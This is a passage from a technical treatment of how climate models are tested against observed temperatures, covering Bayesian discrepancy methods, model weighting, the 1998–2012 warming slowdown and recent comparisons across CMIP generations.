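A group of climate models can supply both a prior and a rough size for the discrepancy. Researchers usually start by assuming that the models are exchangeable. Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, describe this as indifference to labels, which means a model's name gives no information about its results. This assumption is weaker than independence, but closely related models still violate it, so researchers often keep only one model from each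 family.

Treating the real world as exchangeable with the models, as if it were one more model, is harder to justify. Williamson and Sansom object that this rules out real processes that all the models lack. If researchers can name even one such process, the assumption understates the uncertainty. The opposite assumption, that model errors cancel in the average, has the same weakness because it also leaves out errors the models share.

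Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2017), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, use a compromise called coexchangeability, which Rougier and colleagues proposed in 2013. The real climate has the same expected value as the models, but its uncertainty is larger:

$$\text{model} \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2), \qquad \text{real climate} \sim N(\mu, \kappa^2\sigma^2), \qquad \kappa \geq 1$$

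Here $\mu$ is the centre of the models' distribution and $\sigma$ is the spread of their forced responses. Setting $\kappa$ to 1 makes the real world exchangeable with the models, and a larger value allows for errors the models share. Researchers have to choose $\kappa$ by judgement because there are no observations of the future, and the shared error changes so slowly that estimating it from past data would take an extremely long record.

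In the earlier example of 20 models, the average trend was 0.08 °C per decade above the observed one, and the models' forced trends had a spread of 0.04. With $\kappa = 1$ and natural variability of 0.03, the gap is 1.6 standard deviations, the same as in the spread test. With $\kappa = 1.5$, it falls to 1.2. The Bayesian test makes the allowance for shared error explicit, but when $\kappa$ is above 1 the ensemble is even harder to reject than in the spread test.

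### Sansom's test with an energy balance model

Sansom, Cummins and colleagues (2022), in *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature*, applied this framework to 13 CMIP5 models. They represented each one by a simple energy balance model with three layers, which exchange heat and warm at different speeds. They used the distribution of the fitted parameters across the 13 models as the prior for the real climate's parameters, then updated it with 170 years of HadCRUT4 temperatures.

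Sansom and colleagues first fitted the simple models only to the experiment with quadrupled carbon dioxide. This version failed a predictive check, as its predictions for the historical period and the twenty-first century were often wrong by more than six standard deviations. They therefore added a slowly drifting discrepancy term to the forcing, with one part common to all the models and another specific to each. They also added the effect of volcanoes.

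To check the new version, they left out each climate model in turn and treated it as the real world. They gave the method only that model's surface temperatures up to the present and predicted its warming to 2100. About 95% of the errors were now within two standard deviations, as they should be.

The temperature record had very little effect on the estimate of ECS. The median was 3.3 °C in the prior (90% range 2.1 to 5.3 °C) and 3.2 °C after the update (2.1 to 5.1 °C), so the updated range comes mostly from the climate models rather than the observations. The record had more effect on projected warming by 2100 under RCP4.5, which fell from 2.5 °C (1.6 to 4.0 °C) to 2.2 °C (1.7 to 2.9 °C). This is expected because past warming mainly constrains the transient response.

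The leave-one-out check is useful, but it tests only whether the method can predict one climate model from the others. If all 13 models share an error, the method would pass the check and still be wrong about the real world. The main results use $\kappa = 1$, which makes no allowance for such errors, although Sansom and colleagues report that changing $\kappa$ had surprisingly little effect. The common part of the forcing discrepancy also comes entirely from the models. HadCRUT5 shows more warming than HadCRUT4, so repeating the analysis with the newer record would probably raise the projection.

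### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging gives each climate model a weight equal to its posterior probability and combines their predictions. With equal priors and no discrepancy, models A and B get weights of 0.97 and 0.03, and the combined trend is 0.202 °C per decade. With a discrepancy of 0.05, the weights are 0.71 and 0.29, and the combined trend is 0.218 °C per decade. Averaging keeps every model instead of discarding those that fail a threshold, but the weights are unreliable if the likelihood is poorly specified.

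Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, applied the method to 37 CMIP6 models. For each model they fitted a straight line between temperature and cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. They then compared the line with HadCRUT5 for 2016 to 2024 and set the weight as

$$w_k \propto \left(\hat\sigma_k^2\right)^{-n/2}$$

where $\hat\sigma_k$ is the typical size of model $k$'s errors, after removing their year-to-year correlation, and $n$ is 9, the number of years. The highest weight was 0.11, for a NASA model, and seven models had weights close to zero.

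The new estimate of warming was 0.58 °C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a 90% range of 0.37 to 0.79. The IPCC's sixth assessment gives 0.45, with a range of 0.27 to 0.63. Projected warming by 2100 was 2.67 °C with the new estimate and 2.39 °C with the IPCC's, though the ranges overlap substantially.

Nine years is a very short period for ranking models. The formula magnifies small differences, so a model with errors 20% larger than another's gets about a fifth of the weight ($1.2^9 = 5.2$). The period also starts in a warm El Niño year and ends with the exceptional warmth of 2023 and 2024, so chance can easily produce differences of that size. A discrepancy term would make the weights more equal.

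The estimate is probably higher partly because the regression relates all the simulated warming to carbon dioxide, including warming from other gases and from falling aerosol pollution, whereas the IPCC's figure covers only the effect of carbon dioxide. Jiang and colleagues describe their temperatures as anomalies but report an average intercept of 14.93 °C, which looks like an actual temperature. If the models' actual temperatures entered the weighting, a model that is always half a degree too cold would lose weight even if it warms at the right rate.

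They report good results in two kinds of predictive check. In the first, the method reconstructed the warming from 1961 to 2014. In the second, they set the weights with data up to 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021 and predicted the remaining years to 2024. The second is the fairer test, but it can hardly distinguish their estimate from the IPCC's. CO2 emissions are about 40 billion tonnes a year, so the warming the two estimates predict over six years differs by only about 0.03 °C, much less than the effect of an El Niño.

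Massoud and colleagues (2023) instead weighted the models so that their sensitivities matched the IPCC's assessed ranges. This uses far more evidence than nine years of temperatures. However, the weighted ensemble then agrees with those ranges by construction, so the agreement cannot count as a test.

### Inferring the past from the future

In *How Ominous is the Premonition of Future Global Warming?*, Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2020) reversed the usual test by assuming that the projections for 2017 to 2099 were true and using them to infer the temperatures of 1850 to 2016. They then checked whether HadCRUT4 was plausible against those inferred temperatures. They found it implausible and concluded that the projections are therefore doubtful.

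They used CMIP3 projections under four scenarios. Three (A1B, A2 and B1) assume different courses of economic growth and emissions. The fourth, called Commitment, holds long-lived greenhouse gases at their levels in 2000. To link past and future, they modelled the logarithm of global temperature as

$$x_t = f(t, x_{t-1}) + \epsilon_t$$

where $t$ is the year, $x_{t-1}$ is the previous year's value and $\epsilon_t$ is random noise. The function $f$ is unknown, so they gave it a Gaussian process prior. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves in which nearby points tend to have similar values. It doesn't require a formula for the curve, but far from the data its predictions depend mainly on the prior.

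The calculation first learns $f$ from the 83 projected years. It then starts from the observed temperature of 1850 and simulates the years to 2016 many times. To compare the result with HadCRUT4, Chatterjee and Bhattacharya used the score

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\frac{|x_t - M_t|}{\sqrt{V_t + 0.01}}$$

where $M_t$ is the most probable inferred value for year $t$, $V_t$ is its variance and $n$ is the number of years. If HadCRUT4 is plausible, its score should fall within the range of scores for the simulated pasts.

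They ran the test on the best-performing model in each scenario and then on all the models together.

| Scenario | HadCRUT4 score, best model | Expected range | HadCRUT4 score, all models | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1B | 0.127 | 0.099–0.255 | 3.58 | 0.69–0.87 |
| A2 | 0.088 | 0.077–0.152 | 3.81 | 0.69–0.87 |
| B1 | 0.072 | 0.062–0.202 | 3.87 | 0.69–0.87 |
| Commitment | 0.043 | 0.179–1.496 | 3.71 | 0.69–0.87 |

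The single-model tests did not reject the three emission scenarios. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya explain that the inferred temperatures fitted HadCRUT4 well near 2016, which kept the overall score acceptable despite a poor fit near 1850. For Commitment, the inferred past was so uncertain that the record fitted better than expected. The tests that used all the models rejected every scenario, including Commitment, and Chatterjee and Bhattacharya based their conclusion largely on these tests.

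Chatterjee and Bhattacharya also fitted the process to HadCRUT4 for 1850 to 2016 and forecast temperatures to 2099. The most probable forecast temperatures did not rise, and only the Commitment projections tended to lie among them. The forecast broadly agreed with the no-change forecast of Green, Armstrong and Soon. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya accepted that the world has warmed but recommended that governments "do nothing" about global warming until stronger statistical evidence appears.

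They prefer a flexible process that makes few assumptions because they consider the climate too complex for a standard time series model. The projections they downloaded came without any measure of uncertainty, and the simulated temperatures were lower than those observed and rose faster. They therefore think an independent statistical test should complement the physical models.

### What the reversed test measures

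Testing whether a projected future is compatible with the known past is sensible, but $f$ depends only on the year and the previous temperature, not on greenhouse gases. The projections warm because their forcing rises, and the past was cooler because forcing was lower. Without information about forcing, there is no reason to expect the process to infer the right past.

A simple example shows how much forcing matters. A model with a TCR of 1.8 °C warms by about 0.24 °C per decade if forcing grows by 0.5 watts per square metre per decade. If net forcing rose by 2.5 watts per square metre between 1850 and 2016, the same model implies past warming of 1.8 × 2.5 / 3.7 = 1.2 °C, close to the observed warming. Extending the future trend back to 1850 as a straight line implies about 4 °C. The Gaussian process is more flexible than a straight line, but it also has to infer 167 years of past temperatures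 from 83 years of projected ones without information on how the forcing changed.

The published scores show how far the inferred past was from reality. The score adds 0.01 to the variance, which keeps its denominator at 0.1 or above, so a score of 3.58 requires an average gap of at least 0.358 in the logarithm of temperature. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya report that the inferred values were too low, so the inferred global temperature was typically below 10 °C, at least 4 °C colder than the record. Their data included the climate models' simulations from 1900 onwards, which are nowhere near that cold. The test with all the models therefore rejects the past inferred by the Gaussian process, not the climate models' simulations of it.

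They could have detected this with a predictive check on the models. Given one model's temperatures for 2017 to 2099, the process should recover that model's known temperatures for 1900 to 2016. If it can't, its failure to recover HadCRUT4 is not evidence against the projections. Sansom and colleagues checked forecasts in the equivalent way by treating each climate model as the real world.

A second problem is that Chatterjee and Bhattacharya converted the HadCRUT4 anomalies to actual temperatures by adding 14 °C, then compared the result with the models' actual temperatures. Any constant offset between a model and the record therefore counts as an error in every year. This explains why the simulated temperatures looked too low, but such an offset is little evidence about projected warming. Using anomalies would remove the offset but would not correct the lack of forcing.

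The support for the Commitment scenario is also misleading. Carbon dioxide rose from about 370 parts per million in 2000 to 404 by 2016, so the scenario's central assumption of constant concentrations was already false when the forecast began. A forecast that omits forcing can resemble a projection with nearly constant forcing even if the projection is unrealistic.

### Their forecast against temperatures since 2017

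The no-change forecast of Green and colleagues implies that the global mean temperature in every year of this century will be between 13.895 and 14.895 °C, within half a degree of the 2008 value. On the same scale, the HadCRUT5 average for 2016–2025 is 14.92 °C, just above the upper limit. The 2024 average was about 15.1 °C, and Hausfather's estimate for 2026 corresponds to nearly 15.2 °C. Part of the excess comes from the change of record, since HadCRUT5 is up to 0.2 °C warmer than HadCRUT4 in recent years. Even after subtracting 0.2 °C, 2024 is at the upper limit.

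Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's forecast is much vaguer. They report that the whole one-degree band lies inside their 50% range for every year from 2017. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the 90% range is at least 2.4 °C wide, even for the first year. A range of that width centred on the band would run from about 13.2 to 15.6 °C, which includes every temperature observed since 2017.

The forecast therefore passes a consistency test, but so would a forecast of 0.2 °C of warming per decade, which would start from 14.9 °C and stay below 15.6 °C until the 2050s. The range is wide enough to include the continued warming that climate models project, so it is not evidence for doing nothing. The flat central forecast is more specific, but it has been a poor prediction so far, because human-induced warming is now 0.27 °C per decade.

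## Explaining a mismatch: the slow warming of 1998 to 2012

Between about 1998 and 2012, the thermometer record showed little warming, while most climate models simulated much more. Many people called the slowdown a pause or "hiatus", and some took the mismatch as evidence that the models respond too strongly to greenhouse gases. Scientists proposed many explanations over the next few years. Several have published estimates of their effect on temperature, so we can add these up and compare the total with the gap between the models and the record.

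### How large the gap was

In 2013 John Fyfe, Nathan Gillett and Francis Zwiers reported that the world had warmed by 0.14 ± 0.06 °C per decade from 1993 to 2012, significantly more slowly than in the CMIP5 models (quoted in Curry's 2013 blog post, *Overestimated global warming over the past 20 years*). In a conference summary of the same work, they added that statistical tests gave a low probability that natural variability alone had caused the difference (Fyfe, Gillett and Zwiers, 2014). The same models reproduced the rate of warming over 1900–2012, according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's *PCIC science brief* (2013).

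*Evaluation of Climate Models*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2013 report, compared modelled and observed temperature trends, in °C per decade, for 1998 to 2012 and two other periods.

| Period | HadCRUT4 | CMIP5 average | Position of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1998 | 0.26 | 0.16 | above 93 of 114 runs |
| 1998–2012 | 0.04 | 0.21 | below 111 of 114 runs |
| 1951–2012 | 0.11 | 0.13 | close to the average |

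The count of 111 is strict, because each of those runs warmed faster than all 100 versions of HadCRUT4. But the first row shows the opposite error, with the real world warming faster than most models. The very strong El Niño of 1998 comes at the end of the first period and the start of the second, so it raises the first trend and lowers the second. The two 15-year trends average 0.15 °C per decade in the record and about 0.19 in the models. That difference is about a fifth of the gap for 1998 to 2012.

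Two differences need separate explanations. Observed warming slowed from 0.11 °C per decade over 1951–2012 to 0.04 °C per decade over 1998–2012, and the models warmed 0.17 °C per decade faster than the record over the shorter period. A cause can explain the slowdown without explaining the gap between models and observations. For example, if the sun dims and modellers include the dimming, both the real world and the models warm more slowly and the gap stays the same. The IPCC attributed the slowdown in roughly equal parts to natural variability and slower growth in forcing. It attributed the gap mainly to natural variability, with possible contributions from errors in the forcings used in the models and from some models responding too strongly.

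### Errors in the record

Errors in the observations turned out to be one of the largest causes of the gap, although the IPCC's 2013 list of possible causes did not include them. HadCRUT5 shows warming of 0.12 °C per decade for 1998 to 2012, three times the HadCRUT4 figure, and the IPCC reported in 2021 that the other current records give 0.12 to 0.14. The increase comes mainly from better ocean data and from estimating missing Arctic temperatures. The higher figure reduces the gap from 0.17 to 0.09 °C per decade.

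The effect of missing Arctic data is easy to misjudge. If researchers have already masked the models, removing the regions that were not measured, then the models and observations cover the same area and the gaps do not bias the comparison through mismatched coverage. Researchers who then fill the gaps in the observed record also have to restore those regions in the models. The IPCC found in 2021 that masking the models made no difference to its conclusion. Filling the gaps may therefore have helped mostly because the real Arctic warmed unusually fast between 1998 and 2012, which an incomplete record could not show.

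Comparing air temperature in the models with water temperature in the record had a much smaller effect. Blending lowers the average model trend by 7%, the round figure used earlier, from 0.21 to about 0.195 °C per decade.

### Volcanoes, the sun and the models' response

The IPCC estimated the effect of forcing on temperature by dividing the trend in forcing by 2.0 watts per square metre per degree, the typical ratio of forcing to warming in CMIP5 models when carbon dioxide rises steadily. Forcing grew by 0.22 watts per square metre per decade from 1998 to 2011, compared with 0.31 from 1951 to 2011. By this method, the slower growth reduced warming by about 0.05 °C per decade. The IPCC described this as about half of the observed slowdown, which it estimated at 0.06 to 0.08 °C per decade, although 0.05 is closer to two-thirds of that.

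Most of the reduction was natural. The sun's output fell from a maximum in 2000 to an unusually low minimum in 2009, a trend of −0.10 watts per square metre per decade, and a series of small volcanic eruptions contributed another −0.06. At the same ratio, these two trends would have slowed the warming by about 0.05 and 0.03 °C per decade. The ratio probably overstates the effect of such brief changes, because the ocean delays the response.

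Volcanic and solar changes can explain why the models warmed faster than the record only to the extent that the models left them out. The models lacked the eruptions after 2000 and the unusual depth of the solar minimum, but they may have included some of the solar decline. By one estimate, the eruptions account for up to 15% of the gap, or about 0.03 °C per decade.

However, total forcing in the models grew on average by 0.03 watts per square metre per decade less than the IPCC's best estimate, even though the models omitted the eruptions and the solar minimum. Something else in the models must have offset those omissions. Aerosols are an obvious candidate because their forcing is poorly known, both in reality and in the models. Tests with updated forcings disagreed. Schmidt, Shindell and Tsigaridis concluded that new forcings and an adjustment for El Niño could "almost completely reconcile"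 the trends, as quoted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2014). But when Thorne and colleagues updated most of the forcings in a single model in 2015, its trend for 1998 to 2012 did not change significantly.

CMIP6 offered another check, because its historical runs used observed forcings up to 2014. Its average trend for 1998 to 2012 is almost the same as in CMIP5. The IPCC suggests that the newer models' higher sensitivity offset the effect of the improved forcings. This explanation is plausible, but if it is correct, comparing CMIP5 with CMIP6 is a poor way to measure how much the forcings mattered.

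In 2013 the IPCC found that the models' warming from human influences fitted past observations best if scaled down slightly, and it recommended reducing near-term projections by about 10%. Reducing the models' average trend of 0.21 °C per decade by 10% lowers it by only 0.02 °C per decade, far too little to explain the gap. The IPCC also considered a fall in water vapour high in the atmosphere after 2000, which the models may have missed, but judged its effect small because the water vapour recovered after 2005.

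### The Pacific

Pacific trade winds strengthened during the slow warming. They brought more cold water to the surface in the east and pushed heat below the surface in the west, and currents carried some of that heat into the Indian Ocean. Kosaka and Xie's experiment, which set a model's Pacific temperatures to observed values, had already suggested that the Pacific had a large effect on global temperature, though estimates of its size varied widely.

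*Pacific variability reconciles observed and modelled global mean temperature increase since 1950*, by Stolpe, Cowtan and colleagues (2020), compared 18 studies and found that their estimates of the Pacific's effect from 1992 to 2012 differed by a factor of five. In the wider literature, the share of the slow warming attributed to the Pacific ranged from less than a quarter to all of it. Regressions generally gave low values, while experiments like Kosaka and Xie's gave high ones and sometimes attributed more than the whole gap to the Pacific.

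Two choices accounted for most of the spread. First, many regressions treated the observed Pacific temperature as if it were all natural variability. If greenhouse gases alone would have warmed the eastern Pacific by 0.2 °C but it cooled by 0.2 °C, the natural cooling was 0.4 °C, and a regression on the raw temperature counts only half of it. Stolpe and colleagues found that this treatment roughly halves the estimate. The second choice was which model to use. Over a decade, global temperature responds twice as strongly to the same Pacific change in some models as in others, so an experiment with only one model is not a reliable measure.

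To avoid depending on a single model, Stolpe and colleagues searched more than 40,000 years of control runs for 40-month stretches in which the simulated Pacific behaved like the real one. They averaged global temperature over the 20 best matches and repeated the search, moving forward one month at a time, from 1950 to 2018. When they added the resulting Pacific effect to the CMIP5 average, the adjusted average had a correlation of 0.985 with observed annual temperatures. Much of that correlation would exist without the adjustment because both series warm strongly, but the adjusted average also followed observations closely during the slow period.

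Like Kosaka and Xie's result, the larger estimates are too high if the Pacific cooling was partly a forced response that the models lack.

Direct evidence also shows that the models can produce such a period by chance. In *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*, Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues (2016) report that ten of 262 model runs (about 4%) captured the slow warming, and that in those ten the Pacific happened to be in the same cool phase as the real Pacific. The slow warming was therefore unusual for the models but not impossible.

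Ocean measurements help to show whether surface warming slowed because more heat went into the deeper ocean or because forcing stopped growing. In the heat budget $N = F - \lambda T$, the heat flowing into the ocean, $N$, should increase if the forcing $F$ keeps growing while the surface temperature $T$ stalls, but not if $F$ stalls too. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that the ocean kept warming at a rate consistent with the models, and that the Earth's energy imbalance was larger in the 2000s than from 1985 to 1999. These findings fit with the ocean storing more heat below the surface. However, the Pinatubo eruption reduced the imbalance in the earlier period, so the increase does not measure the Pacific's contribution.

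### Do the causes add up?

The table shows the published sizes as shares of the original gap of 0.17 °C per decade. The last column is approximate because it uses the IPCC's ratio for the forcings and applies the Pacific shares to the whole gap, although the studies covered slightly different years.

| Proposed cause | Published size | Contribution, °C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic gaps and ocean measurement bias | observed trend rises from 0.04 to 0.12 | 0.08 |
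| Air temperature compared with water temperature | about 7% of the model trend | 0.01–0.02 |
| Small eruptions missing from the models | −0.06 W/m² per decade | 0–0.03 |
| Solar decline missing from the models | at most −0.10 W/m² per decade | 0–0.05 |
| Models respond too strongly | about 10% of the model trend | 0.02 |
| Pacific variability | about a quarter to all of the gap | 0.04–0.17 |

The low estimates add up to about 0.15 °C per decade and the high ones to 0.37 °C. The high total is more than twice the gap, so the high estimates cannot all be right.

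One reason is that adding the studies' estimates together counts some effects twice. HadCRUT5 already includes the filled Arctic and the ocean corrections, so adding Cowtan and Way's increase or NOAA's revision repeats a correction. A Pacific estimate made to close the gap with HadCRUT4 is too large for the smaller gap with HadCRUT5. Experiments that push a model's Pacific towards observations also include any cooling there caused by volcanoes or aerosols, which overlaps with the forcing rows. The IPCC obtained its 10% reduction by fitting models to past temperatures, so a naturally cool period near the end of the record may have contributed to that reduction.

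The IPCC reported in 2013 that forecasts started from the observed state of the ocean were 0.05 to 0.1 °C cooler in their first few years than ordinary runs. Part of this difference came from starting with the Pacific in the right phase, but part may have come from correcting a bias that earlier errors in forcing or response had built up in the model. Nobody knew how much each contributed.

A cautious calculation applies the best-measured corrections first. The improved record leaves a gap of 0.09 °C per decade, blending reduces it to about 0.075, and the full volcanic effect would reduce it to about 0.045. A Pacific contribution near the bottom of the published range is enough to explain the rest. The gap is therefore no reason to assume the models were too sensitive, but it doesn't rule that out. If the Pacific effect was as large as some experiments suggest, the models would have warmed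 too slowly once it is accounted for.

### Marotzke and Forster's test

Most of these studies looked for causes after noticing an unusual period. Marotzke and Forster (2015), in *Forcing, feedback and internal variability in global temperature trends*, instead examined every 15-year period from 1900 to 2012. They used the same 114 runs, masked to match HadCRUT4. The observed trend was below all 114 for the period starting in 1998, but above 110 of them for the period starting in 1927. Across all periods, the observed trend's rank among the runs showed no clear bias. The average 15-year trend was 0.086 °C per decade in the models and 0.088 °C per decade in the observed record.

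They then asked why the runs differ from each other. They started from the earlier formula for warming under steadily rising forcing and added a term $\varepsilon$ for natural variability:

$$\Delta T = \frac{\Delta F}{\lambda + \kappa} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta T$ and $\Delta F$ are trends, and $\kappa$ is again the ocean uptake factor. For each start year, they fitted a regression across 75 runs of 18 models, with the differences in $\Delta F$, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ as explanatory variables. They treated the residuals as natural variability.

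For 15-year trends, the middle 90% of the unexplained part spanned 0.26 °C per decade, compared with 0.11 for the explained part. For 62-year trends, the explained part was larger than the unexplained part (0.081 compared with 0.059), and almost all of it came from differences in forcing. Differences in $\lambda$, which determines a model's climate sensitivity, contributed about 0.01 °C per decade or less. Marotzke and Forster concluded that the claim that models systematically respond too strongly to greenhouse gases "appears to be unfounded".

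Their estimate of variability also allows a rough test of whether chance could explain the gap. A 90% range of 0.26 °C per decade corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.08 °C per decade. The original gap of 0.17 is then about 2.1 standard deviations, and chance would produce a shortfall that large in fewer than 2% of periods. The gap of 0.09 with HadCRUT5 is 1.1 standard deviations, which chance would produce about one time in eight. Most of the improvement in this test comes from correcting the thermometer measurements.

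### The charge of circularity

Lewis, who had also criticised the interpretation of early model projections, argued that the regression was circular. CMIP5 models do not report their historical forcing, so Forster and other researchers had calculated it from each model's energy imbalance and temperature:

$$F = N + \lambda T$$

*Marotzke and Forster's circular attribution of CMIP5 intermodel warming differences* (2015) pointed out that the regression explains temperature partly with temperature. It also objected that 75 runs from 18 models do not provide 75 independent data points, and that the values of $\kappa$ were unreliable. Its own estimates of $\kappa$, based on the models' simulated warming over 1951–2012, ranged from about half to two and a half times the values Marotzke and Forster used.

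Lewis also doubted the conclusion on physical grounds. Aerosol cooling can hide a model's high sensitivity over a century, but he argued that over the most recent 35 years, when aerosols had changed little, the more sensitive models simulated much faster warming than was observed.

*Marotzke & Forster response* argued that adding $\lambda T$ removes a dependence on temperature. A warmer planet loses more heat to space, so $N$ already contains $-\lambda T$, and adding the same amount back leaves the forcing. Marotzke and Forster defended their values of $\lambda$ and $\kappa$, saying they came from idealised experiments, where the forcing is strong and well defined. In a comment below the reply, Forster agreed that temperature appears on both sides of the regression but disagreed about what follows from it. He and Marotzke conceded that an imperfect correction makes the split between forcing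 and feedback ambiguous, particularly over 62 years, but said this did not affect the total for natural variability.

A small example shows when the correction fails. Suppose a model's $\lambda$ is 1.2 in the idealised experiment but effectively 1.5 over the historical period. Its imbalance is then $N = F - 1.5T$, and the calculated forcing is

$$N + 1.2T = F - 0.3T$$

If the two values of $\lambda$ agreed, temperature would cancel and there would be no circularity. Here, warming of 0.15 °C per decade makes the estimated forcing trend too low by about 0.045 watts per square metre per decade, or roughly 15% of the true trend. The pattern effect makes such differences in $\lambda$ likely, and Marotzke and Forster acknowledge that $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ change over the historical period.

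Lewis was therefore right that the regression cannot cleanly separate forcing from sensitivity in the long trends. The result for 15-year trends is more reliable, because random variation dominates over short periods. Lewis himself thought it quite likely that variability explains most of the differences between simulated and observed 15-year trends, "except perhaps recently".

Marotzke and Forster also claim more about sensitivity than their method can support, even without the circularity. Their regression compares models with one another, so it would not reveal a $\lambda$ that was too low by the same amount in every model. They also found that temperature trends could not distinguish models whose $\lambda$ varied by a factor of three, so the trends could not show that the models' sensitivity was right either. The only period in which they found the HadCRUT4 trend entirely outside the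 ensemble was 1998 to 2012, so the models might have lacked some cooling influence or an unusual uptake of heat by the ocean.

### Was there a slowdown at all?

Other researchers questioned whether there was anything to explain. Karl and colleagues wrote in 2015 that their corrected NOAA record did not support the notion of a slowdown. In 2016 Stephan Lewandowsky, James Risbey and Naomi Oreskes found "no evidence that identifies the recent period as unique or particularly unusual". Climate Lab Book's *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* quotes both statements and describes the commentary by Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues as mainly a reply to those claims.

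Fyfe and colleagues agreed that warming had never stopped and that "pause" and "hiatus" were unfortunate words, but they disagreed with Karl's team about the baseline. Karl's team had compared the recent trend with 1950 to 1999, which includes two decades when growing aerosol pollution roughly cancelled the warming from greenhouse gases. Including those decades lowers the baseline trend, which makes a slowdown hard to find. Fyfe and colleagues preferred 1972 to 2001, when human forcing grew fairly steadily, and found that warming from 2001 to 2014 was significantly slower. Satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere, which don't have the Arctic gap, also showed a slowdown.

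The ratio of the temperature trend to the trend in human forcing was slightly above average for 1972 to 2001 and clearly below average for 2001 to 2014, so slower growth in human forcing could not explain the slower warming.

Fyfe and colleagues' baseline also has a weakness. They chose 1972 to 2001 partly because the Pacific was in its warm phase throughout, but natural variability probably made those decades warm faster than the forced trend. The comparison shows that warming was slower than in the preceding decades, but part of the contrast comes from their unusually fast warming, so it doesn't show that the forced warming slowed by the same amount. Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes were asking whether a fluctuation of this kind was unusual, and a real slowdown can still be an ordinary fluctuation.

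*Reconciling controversies about the 'global warming hiatus'* (Medhaug, Stolpe and colleagues, 2017) traced the contradictory conclusions to differences in definitions and datasets. Researchers could get different answers from the same temperatures depending on whether they tested if the trend was zero, if it had changed or if it disagreed with the models. The paper found that accounting for forcing changes, ocean heat uptake, natural variability and incomplete data coverage together reconciled the models with the observations.

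### The 2021 verdict and later temperatures

By 2021, the 1998 to 2012 trend in every record that the IPCC assessed lay between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated trends. The panel had high confidence that the observed trend was consistent with both CMIP5 and CMIP6. However, a wide ensemble passes this spread test easily, and all the observed trends were still below the model averages. The IPCC had very high confidence that the slowdown was temporary and that natural variability, together with volcanic and solar forcing, had caused it, but it judged that no single cause could be identified robustly.

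In 2013 the IPCC made a prediction that could test its explanation. It expected most 15-year trends in the near future to be larger than the one for 1998 to 2012, barring a major eruption. The Pacific then moved towards its warm phase, and the El Niño of 2014 to 2016 contributed to three record years in a row. The panel had also projected that the average for 2016 to 2035 would likely be 0.3 to 0.7 °C above that for 1986 to 2005. According to Climate Lab Book, temperatures from 2016 to 2021 were in the warmer half of that range. Ed Hawkins, who runs the site, suggested there was a case for raising the lower limit to 0.4 °C, mainly because of what scientists had learned about the missing Arctic data.

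The early emphasis on the Pacific is now the best-supported explanation, because warming sped up again, as it would after a temporary natural swing. The volcanic and solar explanation is partly supported. The IPCC has medium confidence that forcing missing from CMIP5 contributed to the mismatch, but low confidence in the size of the net effect. The 2013 assessment's main omission was the error in the temperature record, which accounted for nearly half of the original gap. Excessive model sensitivity was the weakest explanation for these 15 years, though the period was too short to show whether the models warm too fast over several decades.

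## Judging current models: fast-warming models and the recent surge

After the slow years, the mismatch reversed, and global temperature has risen faster since 2011 than in most CMIP5 runs. It jumped in 2023 and set a record in 2024. But since 1970, the CMIP6 models have on average warmed faster than observed. Critics can therefore use the same temperature record to argue that models warm too much or too little, depending on which generation of models and which years they choose.

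### Three generations over three periods

In a December 2025 post on The Climate Brink, Hausfather compared all three generations of models with observations. He used one run per model and took the middle 90% of runs as the range. The observations came from Berkeley Earth, GISTEMP, NOAAGlobalTemp and ERA5 and ran up to October 2025. The last row of the table shows the CMIP6 models that remain after screening by TCR.

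| Models | 1970–2025 (56 years) | 2001–2025 (25 years) | 2011–2025 (15 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | average close to the record | record near the top of the range | record above the range |
| CMIP5 | average about 10% too fast | record in the upper part of the range | record above the range |
| CMIP6 | average 23–25% too fast | record close to the average | record slightly above the average |
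| CMIP6, screened | average similar to CMIP5 | record inside the range | record inside the range |

As RealClimate notes, part of the CMIP6 excess comes from comparing the models' air temperatures with a blended record. Lowering the model trends by 7% to allow for this reduces the CMIP6 excess to about 15% and nearly removes the CMIP5 excess.

The observed trend over the last 15 years was about 0.4 °C per decade. According to Hausfather, CMIP5 is now further from the record than it was during the slow warming of 1998 to 2012. But the recent period began with a strong La Niña in 2011 and ended soon after an El Niño, and unusual years near either end of a short record have a large effect on its slope. If year $i$ lies $d_i$ above the underlying line, the fitted trend changes by

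$$\Delta b = \frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}\sum_i d_i\,(t_i-\bar t)$$

where $n$ is the number of years and $\bar t$ is the middle of the period. Suppose 2023, 2024 and 2025 were each 0.15 °C above the line. They would then add 0.10 °C per decade to the 15-year trend, 0.04 to the 25-year trend and only 0.01 to the 56-year trend.

Marotzke and Forster's estimate of natural variability, a standard deviation of about 0.08 °C per decade for 15-year trends, shows whether chance could explain the rest. If forced warming were still 0.2 °C per decade, a trend of 0.4 would be 2.5 standard deviations too high, and chance would produce a trend at least that high less than 1% of the time. If forced warming is now 0.27 °C per decade, the same trend is 1.6 standard deviations too high, and the probability rises to about 5%. The recent trend is therefore good evidence that forced warming has sped up, but weak evidence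 that it has reached 0.4 °C per decade.

### Trends for every start date

To avoid relying on three chosen periods, Hausfather also calculated the trend to the present from every start year between 1970 and 2011. He plotted the observed trends by start year, over a band showing the range of model trends. The plot shows whether a model passes only for a convenient start date.

The observed line rises towards the right because warming is faster for later start dates. It moves above the CMIP3 range for start dates after 2002 to 2004, depending on the record, and above the CMIP5 range for trends over the last 18 years. Within the full CMIP6 range, it begins near the bottom, stays low for start dates up to the early 1990s and reaches the average for start dates in the mid-2000s. No unscreened generation of models has an average that matches both the long and short observed trends.

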